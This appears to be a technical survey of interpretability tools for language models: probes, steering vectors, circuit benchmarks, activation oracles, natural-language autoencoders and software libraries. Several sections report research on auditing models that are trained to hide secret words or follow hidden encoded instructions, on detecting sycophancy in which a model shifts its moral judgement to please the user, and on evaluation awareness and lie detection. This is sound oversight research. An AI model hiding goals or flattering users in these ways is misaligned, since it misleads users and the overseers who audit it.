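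Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best at locating variables. It uses training examples of successful swaps to learn the directions that hold the variable. For the position variable in Gemma 2 2B, DAS averaged 79% across layers, compared with 56% for a learned selection of individual numbers from the activation, 48% for a learned selection of SAE features, and 43% for swapping the whole activation. Across most of the benchmark, SAE features did no better than the raw numbers. The SAE features were selected with supervision, which had made SAEs effective at steering but was not enough for locating variables.

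Every method did badly on one variable, the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. DAS scored 31% on Gemma, about chance. The model may add numbers without computing this variable, in which case no method could have found it.

DAS and EAP-IG-inputs were not compared with each other, and a comparison would have been difficult because their outputs differ. EAP-IG-inputs returns a list of connections for a task, while DAS returns directions at a chosen place in the network for a variable the researcher has already proposed. Locating a computation therefore involves at least two questions, and a researcher who wants to answer both needs two tools. Compute also affects the choice of tool. Zhang and colleagues recommend forming hypotheses with the methods that need the least compute, such as looking for large activations or applying the logit lens, and confirming them with causal methods,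 which need more. They place probing in between.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition based on MIB, held later in 2025. One team averaged the importance scores from several circuit methods and got the best CPR. Another kept only connections whose effect had a consistent sign across samples of the data, and did especially well on CMD. Even for a fixed model and task, the ranking of methods could depend on the metric. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, the second team's method beat EAP-IG-inputs on CPR, 1.22 to 1.05, but lost on CMD, where lower is better, 0.45 to 0.14. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner".

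In the contest for variables, one team clearly improved on DAS by extending it with non-linear functions. In Llama, the score for the variable "which continent a city belongs to" rose from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function can learn a variable on its own even if the model doesn't use it, so these gains need further checks. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that divides the activation space into regions. On MIB's variables, it consistently beat the other methods that learn their features without labels, and it often steered better than SAEs. Neither AxBench nor MIB included activation oracles in its original comparison.

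### Why the best probe is not the best steering direction

A probe and a steering vector are both directions in the same space, and the probe's direction is evidently related to the concept. AxBench leaves open why steering along it has so little effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studies this question using a family of directions ranging from a good probe to the mean difference.

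Call the activation h and the direction w. The probe's score is wᵀh, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. As before, Δμ is the mean difference. We also need Σ, the within-class covariance, which records how much activations vary around their own group's average. Along w, the average scores of the two groups are wᵀΔμ apart, and the scores within a group have variance wᵀΣw. How well the probe separates the groups depends on the ratio

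d′ = wᵀΔμ / √(wᵀΣw).

Making w longer doesn't change this ratio, so we can fix wᵀΣw = 1 and look for the w that makes wᵀΔμ largest. At the maximum, the gradients of the two expressions must point along the same line, which means that Σw is proportional to Δμ. Hence the best probe is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

This is the Fisher discriminant, a standard tool in statistics. It shrinks the mean difference along the axes where activations are noisy. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

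Now fix the ordinary length of w instead, wᵀw = 1. The same argument gives w ∝ Δμ, the mean difference. A mixture of the two conditions, wᵀ(Σ + λI)w = 1, where I is the identity matrix, gives everything in between:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

When λ is close to zero, the noise correction is at full strength. As λ grows, Σ matters less and w turns towards Δμ. Adding λI also makes Σ invertible. Σ has thousands of rows and columns, and researchers usually estimate it from fewer examples than that, so it has no inverse on its own. Sadeghi and Becker state λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because the raw values differ enormously between models.

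#### An example with two numbers

Suppose activations have two entries and Δμ = (1, 1), so the class means differ by the same amount in both. Within each class, the entries are uncorrelated, with variance 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the first is much noisier.

The best probe is Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4), so it relies almost entirely on the second entry. It is about 41 degrees from the mean difference, since the cosine of the angle between them is 4.25 / (1.414 × 4.008) = 0.75. Its d′ is √4.25 = 2.06. For normal distributions, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2) = 0.93, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean difference gives both entries equal weight, so the noise in the first entry lowers its d′ to 2/√4.25 = 0.97 and its AUROC to 0.75.

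| Direction | Angle to Δμ | AUROC as a probe | Share of a push that goes along Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe (λ = 0) | 41° | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| λ = τ = 2.125 | 24° | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mean difference (λ → ∞) | 0° | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The last column is about steering, and assumes that the rest of the network responds to movement along Δμ, the line on which the two groups differ. A push of fixed length along the mean difference has its full effect, while the same push along the best probe has only three quarters of that effect. The probe gives the first entry little weight because that entry is noisy, which makes sense for detection. But half of the difference between the groups lies in that entry, and a push along the probe barely moves it.

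We can also recover the mean difference from the probe. If the groups are equally common, the total covariance matrix of the activations in this example has 4.25 and 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it. Multiplying this matrix by the probe (0.25, 4) gives (2.06, 2.06), which points along the mean difference (1, 1). So texts that score higher on the probe have activations that differ, on average, along the mean difference and not along the probe. Sadeghi and Becker show that this always holds for the Fisher discriminant.

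Given the assumptions, we can derive mathematically which direction is best for reading, but not which is best for steering, because that depends on what the later layers do with the change.

#### A fixed budget for side effects

A fair test of steering has to control for how strongly each direction affects the model. Almost any direction will change the output if the steering vector is long enough, and some disturb the model more than others at the same length. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at equal side effects. They measure the side effect, K, by steering the model on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and averaging the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its next-token predictions with and without steering. The divergence is zero when the predictions stay the same.

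They set the budget at the K that the mean difference produces at a moderate strength. For Llama and Qwen, that strength is a push one tenth as long as the activation. They then steered with every direction at six strengths and interpolated to find each direction's effect at that budget. This prevents a direction from winning just by disturbing the model more on neutral text, but the budget doesn't measure damage to longer answers or to the task itself.

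#### Results in three models

Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on truthfulness, using true and false answers to trivia-style questions, and on sentiment, using restaurant-style reviews. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had λ between τ and 3τ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions were much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ.

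For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ, which was close to the best probe in every model, shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe at first seemed to steer about as well as the mean difference, and a direction in between steered 27% to 56% better. Much of this depended on the texts. The probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the same short texts, the direction at λ = τ had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect, and the advantage of an in-between direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma.

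To check whether the result depended on the layer, Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths in each model, which gives 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each, they found the set of directions statistically indistinguishable from the best probe, and the set statistically indistinguishable from the best steering direction. In 59 of the 60, the steering set lay further towards the mean difference, and in 55 of those the two sets did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, an early layer where the mean difference did not steer towards truth. The 60 results come from three models and two datasets, so they are far from independent, but they make it unlikely that the separation is an accident of one layer.

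The two-number example also predicts the results quite well. If only the part of a push along the mean difference Δμ matters, we can calculate the whole steering curve from the angles and the side effects. The calculated curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured ones. In the real models, the probe end of the family had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, compared with 0.75 in the example, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. The predictions were too low for Gemma and for some sentiment results, so other parts of the push must sometimes matter too.

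The mean difference detected concepts as well as the probe did in AxBench, but not in Sadeghi and Becker's study. The two studies used different concepts. AxBench also scored the activations at every token and kept the highest score, while Sadeghi and Becker scored only the last token. The mean difference may be a good detector when the groups differ in something obvious like the topic, and a poor one when they differ in whether an answer is true. In both studies, it steered better than a probe.

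Other work also finds that detecting information in a model does not guarantee being able to change its behavior. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a probe on Llama 3.1 70B distinguished two kinds of heading in the model's reasoning perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but concludes that at that scale, being able to separate the headings did not mean being able to control tool use. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites tool-calling agents in which a probe reached 99% but the model still failed to act on the information.

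Steering can also work when a detection tool fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. On one Llama model, adding the vector gave 88% accuracy on capitals, while the logit lens found the right answer among its top ten tokens only 5.6% of the time. In all 72 combinations of task and model, steering did at least as well as the lens. A trained probe might have found what the logit lens missed, so the result is weaker than the title suggests, but an uninformative reading is still no reason to give up on steering.

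Sadeghi and Becker advise against reusing a probe direction for steering without checking how well it steers. Anyone who already has labelled examples can fit a probe for detection and a mean difference for steering without collecting new data, because the same recorded activations give both Δμ and Σ. Sadeghi and Becker also found that probes usually keep more of their performance than steering directions do when reused across models.

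## Tools that answer any question, compared with tools built for one task

AxBench and MIB tested tools that researchers had fitted to a concept or task chosen beforehand. Each new concept needs new examples and a new fit. An activation oracle might remove that step, because the user only has to write a question. Anthropic's summary of the project compares oracles to probes "on demand". A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a question. Both accept far more kinds of request than a probe does, but they may answer each one less accurately.

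### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues build an oracle from a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter added. The copy can already answer questions about text, and training teaches it to accept activations as input too. Training uses about a million examples of three kinds, each pairing some activations with a question and the correct answer.

1. *Questions about instructions* (64,000 examples). The target model has a system prompt telling it, say, to act like a pirate. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and has to answer a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" These examples come from an earlier project called LatentQA.
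2. *Classification* (336,000). Karvonen and colleagues turned seven existing labelled datasets into yes/no questions, for instance about whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
3. *Predicting nearby text* (600,000). The oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and has to write the tokens that came just before or just after it.

The third task, text prediction, needs no labels because the text itself contains the answer. In a test on Qwen3-8B with 400,000 examples in total, using 60% of them for text prediction improved most of the oracle's scores, even though that left fewer real questions to learn from.

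To use the oracle, someone runs the target model on a text and records activations at one layer. The oracle's prompt names that layer, contains one placeholder token for each activation, and ends with the question. The oracle processes the prompt normally through its first two layers. Then, at each placeholder, the program adds the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after rescaling v to the same length as h:

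h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

For example, if h = (3, 4), its length is 5. If v = (0, 20), rescaling it to that length gives (0, 5), and adding the result to h gives h′ = (3, 9). This is the same operation as steering, applied to the oracle. Rescaling removes information about the original activation's length and keeps only its direction. It also lets the oracle take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without separate calibration. LatentQA overwrote h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

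### How an NLA differs

An NLA learns without questions or answers. If h is the original activation and ĥ is what its second half, the reconstructor, recovers from the verbaliser's description, training tries to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

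where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing h̄ every time, and 1 is perfect.

A verbaliser that starts as a plain copy of the target model writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many passages, and trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the passage's last activation. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then favoured descriptions that let the reconstructor come closest to h, and raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

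None of this rewards the verbaliser for being truthful or even readable, so the two halves could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But many of the details are false. Given a text about Korean history, the NLA named a royal chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that reappeared at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

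A tool that works without a question can reveal something researchers hadn't thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. With an oracle, they would have had to think of asking about Russian, and the oracle could then have guessed the answer from the question.

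An NLA fitted to describe activations can also steer the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the NLA's description to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Nobody has shown that an NLA steers as well as a mean difference does.

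Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also fine-tuned their verbalisers on LatentQA to answer questions. The resulting oracles did better than one with no earlier training on activations, but an oracle first trained to predict the preceding text was often as good and took less compute to train. Rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's score by 10 points.

### The results of December 2025

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles mainly on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers demanded the word, recorded the model's activations as it processed the demand, and asked the oracle "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. Another model followed instructions hidden in an encoded part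 of its prompt. The oracle recovered these instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box tool, though a black-box method did better than both. The oracle also beat the earlier white-box tools at identifying the gender a model assumed its user to be.

In a fourth test, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and an AI agent used the oracle's answers to work out what the fine-tuning was about. The agent scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with a specialised tool that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 meant that the agent had identified the topic, such as financial advice, but had not recognised that the advice was bad.

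All these models were fine-tuned copies, so the oracle was operating far outside its training data. It was also easy to use. The researchers wrote two questions for each kind of secret and kept the better one, while the earlier tools needed pipelines of up to four steps.

Accuracy was lower on PersonaQA, where fine-tuning had taught models facts about 100 invented people. The oracle had to state a fact about a person, such as their favourite food, from a prompt containing only their name. The open models' oracles averaged about 14%, compared with 5% for a copy with no oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned models may be partly responsible for the low scores. They answered open questions about these people correctly over 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts.

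The best earlier white-box tools in the secret-keeping tests used the logit lens or SAEs, not probes, and PersonaQA had too few examples of each attribute to train a probe. The results therefore show that an oracle can beat other tools when there are no labels for the question, but not how it compares with a probe when labels are available.

### Vague answers, invented detail and text inversion

Three months later, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released oracles on less artificial problems, mostly the step-by-step reasoning of Qwen3 32B. Of 77 answers, 49.4% were vague or generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any maths problem.

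The oracle's more specific answers were often wrong. When the model was counting ways to arrange plates, the oracle's answer was about arranging the letters of "BANANA". When the model was calculating how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle's answer mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

Even correct answers can mislead because of *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the text near an activation and answers from that. Suppose the model has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle's answer is that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The oracle may have detected uncertainty, or it may only have recovered the words, which the user could have read anyway. Oracles are especially prone to this because most of their training examples ask for nearby text. Text inversion can affect any tool that reads activations, including probes.

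Jakkli and colleagues ran three tests in which recovering the nearby text wouldn't help.

- *Predicting a number.* The model received an arithmetic problem and had to answer without writing any reasoning. From its activations just before the answer, the oracle predicted "10" or "12" again and again, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.
- *Detecting sycophancy.* The model changed its moral judgement to agree with the user but never mentioned the user in its reasoning. Even with activations from the whole reply, the oracle's AUROC was only 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, though the researchers scored it on its own training data, which flatters it.
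- *Noticing missing information.* The model worked on a puzzle that was either complete or lacked a key fact, and the researchers made it write exactly the same words at the point they tested. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs and never identified the missing fact.

An oracle may also be right without reading the activations because it is itself a language model and already knows the answer. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether Qwen was hiding information about topics censored in China. On some of these topics the oracle did better without activations, apparently because oracle training had weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen. Anthropic's summary describes a subtler version. A model's activations may encode several clues that its user is Irish even though the model hasn't drawn that conclusion, and an oracle could draw it and report it as the model's belief.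 A workshop version of the criticism, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends making a run without activations a standard check.

Neither problem explains the Taboo results, because the secret word isn't in the text and an oracle without activations would receive the same input for every word. Jakkli and colleagues found another possible reason for the oracle's success. When they steered a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle mentioned the sea before the model's output visibly changed. Fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may similarly add a strong, constant direction to its activations, which would make such secrets unusually easy to read.

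The oracles also did fairly well when choosing from a list of options. When asked why the model was about to backtrack, an oracle picked the right reason out of four 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the same few words. There were 15 questions, so the gap is about three answers.

### The repair of June 2026

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) aimed to fix these faults in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. The group included Karvonen, who led the original work, and Nanda, who had helped write the criticism. The group built AObench, a set of 11 tests for oracles on Qwen3-8B that covers secret words, sycophancy, vagueness and invented detail, among other things. One test gives the oracle activations from identical words in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ, as they should if it recovers more than the words.

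The original oracle's chance-adjusted score on AObench was 0.244. Replacing LatentQA with a new set of questions raised this to 0.310, the largest single gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions by splitting a piece of Qwen's own reasoning in two and asking about the second part. It chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations. Three further changes brought the score to 0.435: giving the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers at once, training it to predict text from Qwen's own writing instead of web pages, and adding the activations at double strength.

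Bauer and colleagues report a marginal gain in capability and a substantial one in ease of use. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Early in the project, they also trained a model that saw only the preceding text, without activations. It did about as well as the oracle, but they were not sure enough of the result to treat it as strong evidence.

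Some of the original oracle's apparent failures came from how its answers were measured. On a sycophancy task, it nearly always wrote "No", so its accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing, but its AUROC was 0.83. Suppose we subtract the oracle's score for "No" from its score for "Yes", and get −1 and −2 for two sycophantic replies and −4 and −5 for two honest ones. Every difference is negative, so the oracle writes "No" four times and is right twice. But both sycophantic replies have higher values than both honest ones, so the AUROC is 1, and moving the cut-off from 0 to −3 would classify all four correctly.

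Bauer and colleagues think this largely explains the poor result for sycophancy in March. However, Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUROC of 0.60, and a badly placed cut-off doesn't lower an AUROC if it is calculated from the underlying scores. The March test used a larger oracle and only 20 prompts, so the two figures may not be comparable.

The oracle's performance also depends on how many activations it receives. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and graded its answers out of 5. Its average score was 1.26 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. Qwen3-8B, reading the full text, scored about the same as the oracle with 20 activations and lower than the oracle with 50.

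### Deciding which answers to trust

Asking the same question several times can filter out invented answers. On Taboo, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and kept the item only if at least eight agreed. This raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but kept only 19.4% of the items. Out of 1,000 items, the oracle would give about 466 correct and 534 wrong answers without the filter, and about 183 correct and 11 wrong answers with it. The filter therefore suits an auditor who wants a few reliable leads, but not one who needs an answer for every case.

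Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating confidence on the same game, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each. They wanted calibrated estimates, meaning that answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

Asking an oracle how confident it was proved useless. One oracle answered "100" practically every time, and another gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. For free-form answers, agreement among 20 samples gave the most reliable estimate of confidence. This method works best when the sampling temperature, which controls how much the samples vary, is tuned, and five secret words with known answers were enough to tune it. With more labelled data, the probability the oracle assigns to its answer worked about as well after rescaling, and needed one answer instead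 of 20.

If the auditor could list the 20 possible words, the best method was to score each one and take the highest. This also raised accuracy from 41% to 65% on Qwen3-8B and from 22% to 59% on Gemma-2-9B. On every oracle, at least 90% of the most confident half of the answers were right. In free text, the oracle often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the real answer. So an oracle can contain more information than its written answer shows. But a list of candidates turns the open question into a classification task, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list.

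The oracles also needed different settings. Torrielli and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was 6% accurate with activations from halfway up the model and 41% accurate with activations from three quarters of the way up.

### Oracles that learn not to name a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle trained on the original model read a fine-tuned copy better than an oracle trained on that copy. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained oracles on the original and on the copies.

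For copies that had learned only to play the game by giving hints, the oracle trained on the original named the hidden word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a copy hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a copy hiding the same word. The same-word oracles' weakness was specific to the word, not to the model as a whole. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a copy hiding "leaf" gave a much higher probability to "moon", and the one trained on a copy hiding "moon" gave a much higher probability to "leaf".

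The oracle's own activations still contained the hidden word, which a probe could identify far above chance. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored the word most consistently, which suggests that the problem arises as the oracle turns the information into an answer. The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because it was present in nearly all the training activations but was hardly ever the answer to a training question.

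Bersia and Gaintseva used one base model and five planted words. Reusing the oracle from the original model worked much better than retraining it on the model under investigation, and avoided the extra training, so retraining isn't necessarily the safer choice. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse to discuss the word, which were harder to read with any of the oracles.

### Nine tasks where reading the reasoning isn't enough

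The sycophancy and missing-information tests had few examples. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) introduces nine larger tasks about chains of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The tasks include predicting whether a model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens, and detecting whether a user's opinion changed its answer. The researchers labelled the examples by running the model many times from the same point. For example, they labelled a reasoning trace as about to stop if at least 45 of 50 continuations ended soon afterwards.

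They trained three kinds of probe on each task, along with TF-IDF, a simple classifier that uses only how often words occur. They compared these with GPT-5.2, which read the reasoning with no examples or just a handful. Each method had an in-distribution test, where the training and test data were alike, and an out-of-distribution test, where they came from different subjects. For the yes/no tasks, the main score was

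g-mean² = (share of true positives found) × (share of true negatives found).

Random guessing gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and answering "yes" every time gives 1 × 0 = 0.

A trained method beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. The gap was widest for predicting the end of the reasoning, where every probe had an AUROC above 0.90, even when trained without maths and tested only on maths. GPT-5.2 predicted that nearly every trace would stop soon. One version of it output "yes" for every trace and so scored zero.

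The trained methods often did much worse when the subject changed. On moral dilemmas, a linear probe detected sycophancy with a g-mean² of 0.81, and GPT-5.2 with a few examples scored 0.83. When the task changed to judging whether comments were sarcastic, both fell to about chance, and the word-frequency classifier's score dropped the least. Even the good scores may not reflect sycophancy, because the model was also less certain of its answer in the sycophantic traces, and a measure of that uncertainty alone had an AUROC of 0.83.

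Probes trained on moral dilemmas to predict the model's stated confidence scored close to zero on maths puzzles, well below random guessing. One of them still had an AUROC of 0.6, so its cut-off had failed more completely than its ranking, as with the oracle that always wrote "No".

The ranking of the methods varied by task. For detecting whether a model had deferred to a "Stanford professor", GPT-5.2 without examples fell from 0.77 in distribution to 0.46 out of distribution, while a probe that combined activations from the whole trace rose from 0.60 to 0.67, the best out-of-distribution result. An earlier version with five tasks, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, distinguishes "artisanal" methods, trained on data for the task, from "off-the-shelf" ones, and reports strong results for the artisanal methods. The later *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, which adds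 human reviewers and an AI agent with interpretability tools, concludes more cautiously that no method is best on every task. A combination of methods, selected using only in-distribution scores, beat the humans on six of seven tasks.

The standard methods in these comparisons don't include an activation oracle, but Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on the same tasks. The oracles consistently matched linear probes and never clearly beat them. Someone with labels for one of these questions therefore gains no accuracy by training an oracle on them instead of a probe, and the oracle takes more compute to run.

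### What the labels buy

The oracle needs far more labelled data in total, but it needs them at a different time.

| Tool | Labels for its initial training | Labels for each new question | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | About a hundred to several thousand | A score for one concept |
| GPT-5.2 reading the text | None beyond its ordinary training | None, or a handful | A judgement based only on the text |
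| Activation oracle | About 400,000, from existing datasets | None to ask, a few to check the answers | An answer in words to any question |
| NLA | None, but another model writes summaries | Takes no questions | An open-ended description |

The oracle's 400,000 labels are attached to texts rather than activations, so researchers can reuse them for another target model and only have to record new activations and repeat the training. The questions added in the repair are harder to reuse because they concern Qwen's own reasoning, and an oracle for a different model would presumably need new ones based on that model's reasoning.

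How much work an oracle saves on each new question depends on how hard the labels are to get. Ivanova and colleagues trained their sycophancy probes on 6,456 reasoning traces from 181 anecdotes. To label each anecdote, they ran the model 50 times with the user's opinion and 50 times without it. An oracle that needed none of this would save a lot of work if its answers were good enough. But Armstrong and colleagues' sentiment probe needed only 100 labelled reviews. A careful user would want some labelled reviews anyway to check the oracle's answers and set a cut-off, so an oracle saves little work for a concept like sentiment.

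The oracle's advantage is clearer when nobody can collect labels in advance, as with an unknown secret or the reason a model suddenly changed its answer, but its answers are also hardest to check in these cases. With an NLA, the user doesn't even need to know what to ask, but it takes much more compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, and once trained, the NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. A probe needs only one multiplication per activation, so it can check every token a model produces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

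## One interface for many models

Karvonen and colleagues had to train a new oracle for each model, but a user can ask every oracle the same question. Software libraries provide a similar shared interface for probes, steering vectors and the logit lens. A researcher can write one script that reads or changes activations, then run it on Llama, Gemma or Qwen by changing the model name. The researcher usually still has to find a new vector, layer and strength for each model.

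### The same names for the same parts

Researchers usually run open models with Hugging Face's Transformers library. The library has separate code for each architecture, with different names for the same parts. The stack of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama, so a script that reads layer 5 of one fails on the other.

An update to the code can also break a working script. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes one such change, in version 4.54 of Transformers. A Qwen or Llama layer used to return a tuple, a kind of list, whose first element held the activations for every text in the batch. The new version returned the activations directly, so a script that still took the first element would get the activations for the first text only, and might keep running without an error. Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments.

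TransformerLens, a library that Nanda created, originally avoided such problems by rewriting every architecture to fit one common transformer. Scripts then worked on all of them, but each new architecture took a lot of programming, and any difference between the copy and the original was a possible bug. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced that the library now runs Hugging Face's own code, with an adapter for each architecture that matches the original parts to standard names. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the activations entering layer 5 are always called `blocks.5.hook_in` and come as a three-dimensional array, indexed by text, token position and entry in the activation.

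TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* requires an adapter to rename a model's components and to provide settings, such as the type of normalisation, and rules for reshaping weights. An attention block uses three sets of numbers, called queries, keys and values. Llama computes them with three matrices and GPT-2 with one, so GPT-2's adapter has to split the result before a script can treat the two models alike.

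nnsight is more general but standardises less. It works with any model written in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, and that includes image generators. The user writes ordinary Python that reads or overwrites an internal value, and nnsight runs it at the right moment in the model's computation. The same script can run on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, built to let researchers share chips and study models they couldn't host themselves. However, nnsight keeps each model's original names. Dumas's nnterp adds standard names on top of nnsight and tests every model as it loads, checking for example that activations have the right shape and that changing them affects the output. These tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day.

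Stanford NLP's *Introduction to pyvene* describes a library built around interventions. Users can refer to parts of supported models by standard names. The examples include the DAS method for locating variables and an intervention on ResNet, an image classifier.

Speed matters too, because some behaviours have so far been found only in very large models. *vLLM-Lens* cites a study that found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, but not in smaller models. The paper presents an add-on to vLLM, a program for running language models fast. On 16 H100 chips, the add-on ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples with Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, it collected activations about 45 times as fast as TransformerLens and 11 times as fast as the version of nnsight that also uses vLLM. Its developers ran this test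 on the computers they had tuned it for, and they note that on a single chip, a newer version of nnsight is about as fast.

| Library | Models covered | Standard names | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Over 9,000, from more than 50 architecture families | Yes | Experimental support for Mamba; no settled way to spread a model over several chips |
| nnsight | Any PyTorch model | No | The user has to know each model's layout |
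| nnterp | 26 tested model classes | Yes | No attention patterns for four of the classes; no queries, keys or values yet |
| pyvene | Any PyTorch model | For supported models | The user has to point to the right part in other models |
| vLLM-Lens | Models that run on vLLM | For the residual stream | Nothing outside the residual stream |

### Where architectures resist

The residual stream is the easiest part of a model to standardise, because every transformer has one and its activations always have the same three dimensions (batch, token position and hidden size). Probes, steering vectors and activation oracles need only the residual stream, so a single script for any of these methods can work on many models.

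Attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one, are harder to access. Fast implementations of attention never store the whole pattern, so seeing it requires a slower one. nnterp then finds the pattern by the name of a variable inside Hugging Face's code, and Dumas warns that a new release could break this just by renaming the variable.

Some architectures have parts with no counterpart in Llama. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, and TransformerLens needed a special component to support this. Mamba has no attention blocks. TransformerLens can run Mamba models with exactly the same output as the original code, and for Mamba-2 it can compute a matrix to compare with a transformer's attention pattern. But its main set of checks doesn't cover Mamba, because they rely on "transformer-shaped assumptions",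 in the documentation's words.

Even with a standard name for an activation, two researchers may get different numbers from the same model. Older versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights by default when loading it. One adjustment centred everything that GPT-2's layers write to the residual stream, turning an activation of (3, 5, 1) into (0, 2, −2). GPT-2's output is the same either way, because the model subtracts the average before using the activation. The new version leaves the weights alone unless the user asks for the adjustment. Someone comparing old and new recordings under the same name could therefore find a difference caused entirely by the software.

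### What the commands leave open

Steering with nnterp takes one command, which specifies the layers, the vector and the strength. The example in its documentation steers at layers 5 and 10 with a strength of 1.5 and a vector of random numbers. The command runs because the vector has the right length. The software can't check whether the vector represents refusal, sentiment or any concept at all.

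Armstrong and colleagues tested their refusal directions at five strengths from 0.1 to 1.2, looking for the lowest that made each model refuse half of the harmless prompts. Five of the 11 models needed 0.4. Neither size nor family would have predicted the results for the other six. The strength rose with size in the Qwen family, from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8, but in the Gemma family it was 0.4 for the two smaller models and 0.1 for the largest.

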